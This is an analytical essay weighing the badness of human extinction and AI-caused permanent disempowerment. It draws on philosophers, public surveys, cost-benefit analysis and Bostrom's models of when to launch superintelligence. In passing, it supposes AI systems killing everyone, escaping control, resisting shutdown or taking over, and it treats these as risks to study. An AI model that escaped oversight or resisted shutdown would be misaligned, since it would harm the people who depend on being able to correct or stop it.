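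Someone who doubts that numbers matter so much could hold that extra people add value only up to a limit within any one period. Parfit considered this view, using populations of about ten billion to illustrate it. Under such a cap, Sagan's 500 trillion people would still count, because only 5 billion of them live at a time, but a galaxy full of people alive at once would add little. Parfit rejected the view because he could find no plausible limit on the badness of suffering. If only the good were capped, suffering would keep adding up as the population grew, so a large enough population living at one time would be worse than nobody at all, even if nearly everyone in it had an excellent life.

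### Do most people agree with Parfit?

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" to avoid the word's pleasant associations, and lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

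The researchers ran the test on 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at the University of Oxford. They also used a newsletter and social media groups to recruit 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Some participants saw only the basic question. Others saw a version in which the catastrophe struck zebras, or one in which it made people sterile without killing them. A fourth version reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a fifth said that humanity, if it survived, would have a long future without war, crime or depression.

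The table shows the share who judged the second difference greater, among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Participants | Basic question | Zebras | Sterilisation | Long-term reminder | Excellent future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| US public | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| People focused on existential risk | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

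Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people focus on the victims and forget about the long run unless reminded. The zebra and reminder versions support this. The sterilisation version supports it less well, since the increase among Americans fell just short of statistical significance, and most people in both countries still judged the first difference greater even though nobody died. They may have been thinking of the harm to billions who wanted children and couldn't have them.

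The description of an excellent future had the largest effect, but participants who read it were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, which the basic question did not mention. Some of them may have been reacting to that loss rather than to the missing happy lives. The total view depends on the premise that an extra happy person makes the world better, and a separate survey of 183 Americans found only weak support for that premise. Their average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, barely above the midpoint.

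The experiment can't measure how large a weight people would accept. When the smaller catastrophe kills 80%, the loss from the first step is 6.4 billion lives and the loss from the second is 1.6 billion plus F. The second loss is greater if F is more than 4.8 billion, which makes extinction more than 1.6 times as bad as its death toll. On this arithmetic, participants who chose the first difference gave extinction a weight below 1.6, while those who chose the second could have given it a weight of 2 or of 62,500.

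Schubert and colleagues suspect that more careful reflection would bring people closer to Parfit's view, and participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to share it. But the reminder drew attention to only one side of the comparison. Nobody was similarly prompted to think about the victims, so the increase doesn't show which answer people would settle on after considering both sides.

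The American and Oxford samples repeated the British result. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked the public other questions. About two-thirds of American and 70% of Chinese participants said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a failure to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to reach 30% before preventing it should become society's highest priority. For the typical Chinese participant, the figures were 15% and 40%.

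In an experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. Half were first asked the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million, which lowered their threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But it didn't change how they wanted to divide resources between preventing extinction and needs such as healthcare and education. A short course in multiplying probabilities by stakes didn't change another group's priorities either. A regulator who adopted Sagan's weight would therefore have trouble justifying the resulting ranking to the public, even to people who agreed that the stakes were enormous.

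### Extinction as a different kind of loss

Several philosophers think extinction deserves extra weight for reasons that have little to do with the number of lives. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even if humanity survives, billions of people will still die, many of them horribly and too soon. The difference is that other people will outlive them. Mogensen distinguishes writers who want more flourishing lives from those who want to conserve something valuable that already exists, and adds that many other views are possible.

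Parfit gave a second argument for his conclusion, aimed at people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness. They might care most about what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods", meaning the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. Parfit thought the highest achievements were still to come. His example was ethics without religion, which he believed many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. If the best work does lie ahead, this argument could justify giving extinction a large extra weight, though it provides no way to convert a lost theorem or symphony into deaths. The argument also applies in large part to permanent disempowerment. AI systems might continue the science, but people with no influence over their future could hardly go on building a just society of their own.

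Schell called extinction a "second death", the death of humanity on top of the deaths of everyone alive. To separate the two, he imagined a nuclear war that leaves a few million survivors, who might one day repopulate the Earth, and then a substance that sterilises everybody but does no other harm. The substance kills nobody, but the species still ends, so in the formula D is zero and the whole loss is F.

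Schell cared about the unborn, but he placed much of the loss in what the philosopher Hannah Arendt called the "common world", the institutions, cities, arts and sciences that people enter at birth and leave behind when they die. This world outlasts any individual, but extinction would end it. Disempowerment would damage it without ending it. People could still teach, write and remember, but the political part of their shared life would have lost most of its purpose.

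Schell's account is hard to turn into a weight. He argued that usefulness, justice and beauty are standards for comparing things within human life, and make no sense as measures of humanity itself, which is "the measurer, and is himself measureless". Taken strictly, this means no value can be assigned to F. But elsewhere in *The Fate of the Earth* he called the stake infinite and reasoned that a fraction of infinity is still infinite, so even a small risk of extinction belongs in a different class from every other risk.

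If F were infinite, loss of control would rank above the chemical attack at any probability greater than zero. But a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction would also be as bad as a 1 in 10 trillion chance, so an assessor couldn't rank one extinction risk above another. And if a chemical attack had even a remote chance of leading to extinction, it would tie with loss of control again. Although Schell considered the stake infinite, he denied that preventing extinction could justify crimes, and he feared that governments would use human survival as an excuse for repression.

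The philosopher Johann Frick gives a more modest reason. He holds that humanity has final value, meaning that it is worth preserving for its own sake, as people preserve a natural wonder or a great work of art. This value doesn't multiply with each additional person, so doubling the length of the future need not double the loss. It also doesn't imply how many deaths would be as bad as losing humanity. Someone who thought that losing humanity as such was as bad as 800 million deaths would give extinction a weight of 1.1. That would break the tie in the stipulated example, but overestimating the probability of extinction by 10% would produce the same difference.

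Frick's view could apply to disempowerment because he doesn't equate humanity with living human beings. *‘Humanity’*, an essay on what the word covers, discusses his example of generations that follow one another without learning that earlier ones existed. The species survives, but Frick thinks much of what people mean by humanity is gone. A disempowered population would keep its memory and culture, so it would lose less than the people in his example. How much less depends on whether self-government is part of what makes humanity valuable.

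### What the living and the dead have at stake

Scheffler starts with how extinction would matter to people alive today. Suppose you knew that you would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth 30 days after your death. He thinks few people would be indifferent just because they wouldn't live to see it, and many would lose interest in what they were doing. Cancer research, for example, would seem less worthwhile, because a cure may be decades away and because most of its benefit would come from helping many people over a long time. Much political activism, institutional reform and construction also depends on the future in at least one of these ways.

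The asteroid also kills everyone's surviving friends and children, so it is hard to tell how much of the dismay is about humanity. Scheffler therefore uses a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people are infertile but nobody dies early. In its review of *Death and the Afterlife*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the expected result as widespread "apathy, anomie, and despair". This is a conjecture, and some people might find enough satisfaction in friendship, music or care for the last generation.

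If the loss consists of damage to current lives, it has a limit. Making a person's remaining years pointless could hardly be worse for them than death, so for 8 billion people F could add at most the equivalent of another 8 billion deaths, for a weight of 2. Loss of control would then rank above the chemical attack, but halving its probability would restore the tie. Scheffler also claims that the survival of other people matters to us in its own right, and this part of his argument has no obvious limit. Handfield likewise thinks the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the projects and attachments of its last few generations. Reasons like these don't grow with the length of the future, so a billion years would add no more weight than a few thousand.

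Scheffler's argument applies only partly to disempowerment. A cure for cancer would still benefit later patients, and a novelist would still have readers. But someone working to reform a constitution would have much less reason to continue if no later generation could govern itself. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, Scheffler thinks that taking part in a tradition lets people see themselves as "custodians" of its values for the future. That role would also mean little if AI systems decided which values to pass on.

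Past generations may also give us a reason to avoid extinction. Schell quotes the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born, because its aims take many generations to achieve. Extinction would leave that work unfinished. Sagan's *Foreign Affairs* article similarly includes the significance of our ancestors' lives among the things that extinction would undo.

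Critics can reply that nothing done now could harm the dead, and that many of their projects, such as conquest, deserved to fail. Even if the duty is real, the number of people who have lived and died, roughly 100 billion, limits its size. If ending humanity wronged each of them as badly as killing them would have, F would be 100 billion and the weight would be 13.5. Most defenders of such duties would put the wrong far lower. If it were a hundredth as bad, the weight would be about 1.1.

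Whether disempowerment would also fail the dead depends on what the living owe them. Schell cites the Athenian leader Pericles, who asked his city to remember its fallen soldiers, and Abraham Lincoln, who said at Gettysburg that the soldiers' sacrifices obliged the living to devote themselves to the same cause. People who had permanently lost power could still remember the dead, but they could not achieve a cause like Lincoln's, which was self-government.

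## What extra weight remains if only people alive now count?

Loyalty to the living and the dead can give extinction some extra weight, but the largest weights come from counting people who would never exist if humanity died out. A person-affecting view leaves those people out, because it holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. In the best-known statement of this idea, the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. Torres (2025) reports in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that Narveson concluded nobody has an obligation to keep humanity going.

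### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres imagines an AI system far more capable than any human that kills everyone on Earth within a week by means nobody can understand. Torres doubts that this will happen but uses the scenario to separate two things people might object to. "Going Extinct" is the process, with its suffering and early deaths. "Being Extinct" is the state that follows. Almost everyone agrees that the process would be terrible. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because the process is bad. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity afterwards is also a loss. Torres holds an equivalence view.

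In the formula, D corresponds roughly to Going Extinct, although it counts only deaths and leaves out suffering, and F corresponds roughly to Being Extinct. On a graph of how bad a disaster is against the share of the population it kills, a further-loss theorist's line jumps by F at the last death. An equivalence theorist's line rises steadily to 100% without a jump, so they set the existential weight at 1, and the two domains in the stipulated example stay tied.

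The disagreement is clearest when humanity ends peacefully. If everyone freely decided not to have children, an equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in the species dying out, since nobody would suffer or die early. Sidgwick, who held the total view, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

Contractualists reach a position similar to Torres's for different reasons. They hold that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and that only people with something at stake can reject a principle. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons against extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. This leaves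 out the unborn and most of Schell's fears for the common world of cities, arts and sciences.

### Happy lives and miserable lives

Most people think a couple have a strong reason not to conceive a child if they know it would live briefly and in constant agony. Few think a couple have a comparable reason to conceive a child who would be happy. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry. Person-affecting views seem to explain it, because the miserable child would exist and could complain, whereas nobody exists to complain if the happy child is never conceived.

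Applied to the whole species, the explanation implausibly implies that extinction could be an improvement. If future misery counts and future happiness doesn't, F is negative. If one in a thousand of Sagan's 500 trillion future people would have a life so bad that preventing it is worth as much as preventing a death, F is −500 billion, which far outweighs the 8 billion deaths. Some philosophers accept that humanity's absence would be better. Torres counts David Benatar among them, and adds that many who share this view consider any route to extinction wrong if it involves killing or suffering.

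Defenders of the asymmetry can avoid this result by letting happy lives cancel out miserable ones but add no value beyond that. F would then be zero as long as the future was good on balance. This restores the tie but gives up the simple explanation, because the happiness of people who might never exist would then count morally, if only to offset misery.

The other standard difficulty is Parfit's non-identity problem, which arises for the company that buries waste and poisons people 200 years later. A decision on that scale changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, so the people poisoned would never have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the company has not made any of them worse off, and on a strict person-affecting view it has done nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, a permanent AI takeover would harm nobody conceived long after it.

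A person-affecting theorist can count the poisoning in the waste case as a loss by comparing whoever lives in 200 years with whoever would have lived then otherwise. But this gives no reason to regret an empty world, in which there is nobody to compare. Critics who want to recover F must also claim that existing can be good for a person, so that a possible person could have a claim to exist. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) defend the possibility of such claims. Finneron-Burns and Frick both assume that merely possible people can't have them, but Beard and Kaczmarek reply that neither philosopher's moral theory requires this assumption. If they are right, trillions of claims could count again, but they would give extinction a large extra weight only for people who think claims can be added together.

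### Adding up small claims

Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, questions whether expected benefits to different people should be added together. She describes a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay either for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or for AI safety research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives on average, so anyone who adds up expected benefits must choose it. But it would raise each person's chance of survival by only 1 in 2 million, while the treatment would almost certainly save each patient's life.

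Curran uses the case of an unconscious man on a railway track to show why someone might resist the addition. A bystander can save him by stopping the train, but this will make all the passengers very late. Letting the man die seems wrong however many passengers there are. One explanation is that people's complaints don't combine, since no single person suffers the total of everyone's lateness. A more moderate view lets complaints combine when each is serious enough to compete with the complaint on the other side. Ten people facing paralysis of all four limbs could then outweigh one facing death, but no number of late passengers could.

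Curran objects that nobody can predict the far future well enough to improve any particular person's prospects by more than a tiny amount, so each future person has only a tiny claim. If tiny claims can't combine to outweigh large ones, the size of the future gives no reason to neglect the ten patients. This objection is compatible with valuing future lives as much as present ones.

In the stipulated example, someone who refuses to add up small claims can break the tie in favour of the chemical domain. If the victims of a chemical attack could be anyone on Earth, each person faces a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million from either domain, and the claims are equal. But attackers choose targets, and if every attack would strike the same city of 8 million, each resident faces a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from chemical attack. That is a thousand times their risk from loss of control, so they have a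 stronger claim to protection from chemical attack than anyone has to protection from loss of control.

Curran also considers measuring claims by the chance that at least one person will die. That chance is 1 in 10 for the chemical attack and 1 in 10 million for loss of control, so the claim against the attack is a million times stronger. A serious drawback of this measure is that it ignores how many people would die. If the attack would kill one person instead of 8,000, it would still come first, even though loss of control would then have 8,000 times as many expected deaths. Few governments could set safety policy this way, because vaccines, road design and clean air all give very small benefits to very many people.

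### What governments would pay to protect people alive now

Governments usually weigh small risks using cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's cost with the money value of its benefits. Analysts value a reduction in the risk of death by what people will pay for it, which they estimate from surveys or from evidence such as the extra wages employers pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this $7 million the value of a statistical life.

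Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. They treat the three risks as independent and spread the total evenly over the century.

| Step | Shulman and Thornley's figure |
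|---|---|
| Chance of a global catastrophe in a century | At least 17% |
| Chance in a decade | About 1.85% |
| An American's chance of dying in one within a decade | About 1% |
| Cut in the decade's risk from their proposed programme | At least 0.1 percentage points |
| American lives saved on average | At least 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years' discounting at 7% | $646 billion |
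| Cost of the programme | Less than $400 billion |

A 1% risk is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same period. The programme includes vaccine research, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. About 80% of the life-years it saves would go to Americans already alive, so their share of the benefit is worth about $517 billion, which is still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures throughout. With a higher value of life, a lower discount rate and their best guess of a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

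The cut in risk is the least secure step. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large number of worlds like ours and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand, a cut of 0.1 percentage points. They think this threshold is easy to meet, but they have no data to test that. On their cautious figures, the programme breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points, so it would still be worth funding if the true cut were a third smaller than they estimate. The estimate for the pandemic measures is better supported. A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 happens about once a century and cost the United States roughly $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost.

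The AI forecasts are dated. Ord published his 10% estimate in 2020, and it combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Shulman and Thornley also cite a 2022 survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2059. Expected dates have since moved much closer. According to the mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei expects AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" perhaps by late 2026, or a few years later. If human-level AI arrived this decade and Ord's 20% still held, AI could add up to 20 percentage points to the decade's risk, compared with about 1 when the risk is spread evenly over the century. That would make the case for spending much stronger, and the correction doesn't depend on counting future generations.

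### Why the lost-future argument "overshoots"

Shulman and Thornley object that the lost-future argument "overshoots". If losing future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in existential risk. They could pay researchers to abandon any technology that might conceivably add to the danger, or build underground colonies where residents would stay permanently and train to restart civilisation. To pay for this they would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and the arts, and voters would not keep them in office.

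On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $400 billion programme aimed only at preventing extinction would have to reduce the probability of extinction by about 1 in 3,000 for the expected number of American lives saved to justify its cost. If extinction is given Sagan's weight of 62,500, a reduction of about 1 in 180 million is enough.

This objection concerns what a democracy could adopt and leaves open whether the lost-future argument is true. It also applies mainly to large weights. At a weight of 2, a government would pay twice as much to reduce the risk of extinction as its death toll alone would justify, which voters might well tolerate.

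Shulman and Thornley believe that cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy devoted to the far future. The best measures against extinction also save many lives in the near term, so a government would fund them for that reason alone. Once they are in place, each extra measure removes less risk. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it does, a 10% chance of ending humanity, so the risk of extinction is 1%. A monitoring network that halves the second chance removes half a percentage point. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would also remove half a point on their own, but they remove only a quarter of a point if the network already exists.

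### A tie in money

Cost-benefit analysis ranks the two risks in the stipulated example equally. At $7 million a life, removing a 1 in 10 million annual risk of death is worth 70 cents a year to an American, whether the death would come in a chemical attack or together with everyone else's. If the same American value is applied worldwide, removing either risk would be worth $5.6 billion a year. The method supports spending on both domains, and which one gets the next dollar depends on how many deaths that dollar would prevent in each.

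Analysts sometimes value preventing some deaths more than others. American and British authorities have each recommended placing a higher value on preventing a death from cancer than a death in an accident, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley would extend this reasoning to nuclear winter and engineered plagues. It could also apply to nerve gas, which would give the chemical domain slightly more weight per death than a sudden and painless extinction.

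Leaving out the existential weight changes how AI compares with nuclear war. By Ord's figures, an AI catastrophe this century is twice as likely as full-scale nuclear war, so if both killed similar numbers, AI would have about twice the expected deaths. But he puts the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term potential at 0.1%, so anyone who cares solely about existential catastrophe would rate AI a hundred times higher than nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley accept that a government following their method would give nuclear weapons more of its budget than a government focused on the far future would.

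### Can anything else break the tie?

Irreversibility is an obvious candidate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that governments should pay a premium to avoid irreversible harm, because keeping options open is valuable while people are still learning. Suppose a new AI system has a 60% chance of being safe, bringing a benefit of 100, and a 40% chance of being dangerous, bringing a loss of 100. Releasing it today is worth 20 on average. If a year of study would show whether it is safe, the developer could wait and release it only if it is. That is worth 60 on average, minus any loss from the delay. So if a release can't be undone, the chance to wait is worth up to 40.

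This is a good reason for caution over actions that nobody can reverse, such as releasing a system that might resist shutdown. It is a weaker reason to count extinction as worse than its death toll. Death is also irreversible for each of the 8,000 victims of a chemical attack, and it ends all their options. If only living people count, the options lost in extinction are those of the 8 billion who die, and D already includes them. Permanent disempowerment is different because the people who lose their options have to live without them.

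Extinction also leaves no chance to learn from the event. After a chemical attack, police, hospitals and chemical suppliers would change what they do. If the first attack led to safeguards that halved the chance of another, the expected number of attacks in a century would fall from 10 to 5.5, and the expected death toll from 80,000 to 44,000. Loss of control would then rank first by a factor of about 1.8, without any weight on the future.

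That corrects the probabilities, so an assessor whose yearly estimates already allow for learning should not apply it again. People may also get some warning of loss of control. They would learn many of the same lessons from an AI system that temporarily escaped control and did limited damage, which is one reason to investigate smaller incidents closely.

If only harm to people counts, the suffering of survivors can favour the bounded domain, even though extinction would leave nobody to help the injured or rebuild. Survivors of a chemical attack may have damaged lungs or eyes, and thousands of families would grieve. If these harms were as bad as one extra death for every ten people killed, the yearly loss from chemical attacks would be equivalent to 880 deaths, and the chemical domain would rank first. Extinction within an hour would leave no survivors to grieve, but a slow extinction would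 be far worse, because people would watch everyone they loved die while hospitals and food supplies failed. The tie could break either way, depending on how long extinction took.

Concern for posterity is the most promising tie-breaker, because people alive now have it. Shulman and Thornley argue that cost-benefit analysis should include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, even when they gain nothing personally. In one American precedent, an appeals court struck down a federal measure of environmental damage because it ignored the value people place on knowing that a wilderness exists, even if they never visit. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a small group might survive a catastrophe and rebuild.

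The same reasoning yields an existential weight. In the stipulated example, an American's own safety from loss of control is worth 70 cents a year. Someone who would pay another 70 cents to protect humanity's future from that risk gives extinction a weight of 2, and paying another $5 implies a weight of about 8. Even another 7 cents implies a weight of 1.1, which is enough to break the tie.

These amounts are illustrative, because nobody has measured what people would pay to remove a risk of this size. Answers to such questions are notoriously insensitive to scale, so someone who offers $5 to remove a 1 in 10 million risk might offer about the same to remove a risk a thousand times larger. The weight would then be far lower for the larger risk. People might also pay extra to spare strangers from nerve gas, which would add weight to preventing nerve gas attacks. But a weight obtained this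 way can't be too high, because using it would never make the public pay more than it wants to.

### Would faster AI be worth the risk?

If only existing people count, both their large potential gains from AI and their large potential losses matter. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes radically.

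His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without it. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so for any x below 97%. This limit depends heavily on how much medicine improves, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years of life.

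In Bostrom's second model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk, but about 1 in 40 die each year. The table gives the delay that maximises average life expectancy, according to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
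| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

In the model, if the risk that a launch kills everyone falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when that risk reaches about 19%, wherever it started. Another year of research would then cut the risk by nearly two percentage points, but ordinary deaths during that year would take away about as much expected life as the lower risk would save.

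Later versions of Bostrom's model add more realistic preferences. Valuing each year of life 3% more than the next makes distant centuries count for little, which favours waiting. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by only 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. A better quality of life after launch favours launching sooner. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so many of his scenarios favour developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He says the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy, and he leaves future generations for later work.

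Adding them back changes the first model's result. Suppose a death takes away 40 years of life and the future is otherwise equally good with or without superintelligence. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 77% at an existential weight of 10, and to about 1 in 1,800 at Sagan's weight of 62,500. Someone who gives the future a modest weight could still agree with Bostrom about a 20% risk, but someone who accepts Sagan's figure would have to reject nearly every gamble in the table.

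How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on whose interests count. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

Critics have objected both to counting only existing people and to the narrow account of what those people want. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argued that ordinary people care about things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as their children's happiness or the world not ending. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours delay but concern for ageing parents favours speed. He agreed that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis. Another commenter argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to stake everything on remote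 hopes of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago as a result. Bostrom thinks the person-affecting view deserves consideration as one part of a more complex ethics, rather than as the whole truth. He also thinks it describes government behaviour more accurately than equal concern for all possible people would.

In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom says that x could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. The first model would then approve of killing 96% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which almost anyone would call monstrous. Choosing victims may be morally different from letting everyone run the same risk. But the certain killing would leave survivors who could have descendants, so anyone with some concern for later generations has a reason to think the gamble is even worse.

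Haggstrom objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. A developer who launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, unlike a patient who chooses to have surgery. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a launch, and he doubts that people would accept even a 1% chance of extinction in return for a thousand years of life. His doubt is a guess about public opinion, though it fits the caution many people show about much smaller medical risks.

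Even someone who wants superintelligence soon has a reason to test for loss of control. Bostrom modelled periodic safety tests in eight scenarios, and they improved the expected outcome in every one. In a scenario where development took five more years, testing lengthened the average pause before launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk of extinction from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, where the system already existed, testing shortened the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because good results allowed an earlier launch.

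## How large is the future that would be lost?

Someone who gives future people the same weight as living ones still has to estimate how many there will be. Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion and Bostrom's of 10,000 trillion both depend on humanity surviving for millions of years after avoiding one catastrophe. If another catastrophe is likely to follow within a few centuries, avoiding the first one saves far fewer future lives.

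### Thorstad's simple model

The philosopher David Thorstad works this out in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a model he credits to Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk, r, that humanity goes extinct. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − r, through two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The model counts a century's value only if humanity reaches the end of it. Adding up all the centuries gives:

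**expected future = v(1 − r) / r**

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If a policy cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, it raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving is worth this century plus the expected future after it, or v/r, where v is the value of one century. The policy therefore adds f × r × v/r, which equals f × v. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, the policy removes more of it, but survivors can expect a future that is shorter by the same factor. Even a policy that cut a 20% risk by a tenth in every century to come would add only five-ninths of a century.

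The table shows the weights the model gives for the stipulated example, assuming 10 billion lives per century and counting each future life prevented as one death.

| Risk per century (r) | Expected future | Future loss (F) | Weight (w) | Yearly loss from loss of control | Probability at which the domains would tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | 40 billion | 6 | 4,800 | 1 in 60 million |
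| 1% | 99 centuries | 990 billion | 125 | 100,000 | 1 in 1.25 billion |
| 0.1% | 999 centuries | 10 trillion | 1,250 | 1 million | 1 in 12.5 billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 million centuries | 10,000 trillion | 1.25 million | 1 billion | 1 in 12.5 trillion |

Loss of control outranks the chemical attack in every row, but in the first row only by a factor of six, and a modest disagreement about probability could erase that lead. In this model, believing that the risk is high and will stay high lowers the weight on extinction, even though people who want to give extinction priority often argue that the risk is alarmingly high.

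The r in the table is the risk from all causes together. In the example, loss of control is assumed to contribute only 1 in 100,000 per century, so nearly all of a 20% risk would have to come from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war. The yearly loss from any one danger is roughly 100 million lives multiplied by its share of all existential risk. Loss of control therefore ranks above the chemical attack if it makes up more than about 1/125,000 of the total risk.

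### Errors in the earlier arithmetic

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that earlier researchers' estimates were wrong because the researchers confused cumulative risk with the risk in one period, ignored background risk from other dangers, and neglected how populations change.

Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. He multiplied that reduction by his conservative figure for future lives, which is correct only if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years that figure covers. The risk per century has to be below about 2 in a million for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. One generation can't lower the risk that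 far. If people now run a one-in-ten risk, the next 100,000 centuries would have to be perfectly safe to bring the average down to one in a million.

To show the effect of background risk, Thorstad reworks a much-cited 2017 estimate by the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of biological extinction by 1%, in a world that would otherwise support 10 billion people for a million years. The table shows the effect on one of their three models.

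| Assumptions | Cost of saving a year of life |
|---|---|
| No other extinction risks, and the cut lasts forever | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, and the cut lasts forever | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, and the cut lasts one century | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| Total risk of 1% per century, and the cut lasts one century | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so the programme might still be worth funding in the third row. But Thorstad puts the cost of a year of life through the best global health charities at about $100, which would make them a better use of money than the programme in every row but the first.

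The same correction reduces Bostrom's 10,000 trillion future lives to 4 billion if the risk is 20% per century and to a trillion if it is 0.1%. The largest estimates shrink by an even greater factor but remain enormous. One calculation puts 10^36 lives in a fully settled Milky Way. At a 20% risk Thorstad still gets 4 × 10^25, but only because he generously assumes that the galaxy is full from the start. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and at that risk humanity's chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 10^97.

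Estimates like these are based on how many people a planet or galaxy could hold. Demographers' estimates of how many people there are likely to be are far lower. Women now have an average of about 2.3 children, down from more than five in 1965, and a population shrinks once that average stays below about two. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if it settled at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. That gives a weight of between 3.5 and 4.75, even if extinction were otherwise impossible.

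Groups that have many children might eventually reverse the decline, or technology might make raising them easier. Thorstad doubts both, because birth rates are falling in high-fertility groups too, and washing machines and disposable nappies did not stop the overall fall. Still, the projections extend a few decades of data over two thousand years, and he accepts that they could be wrong.

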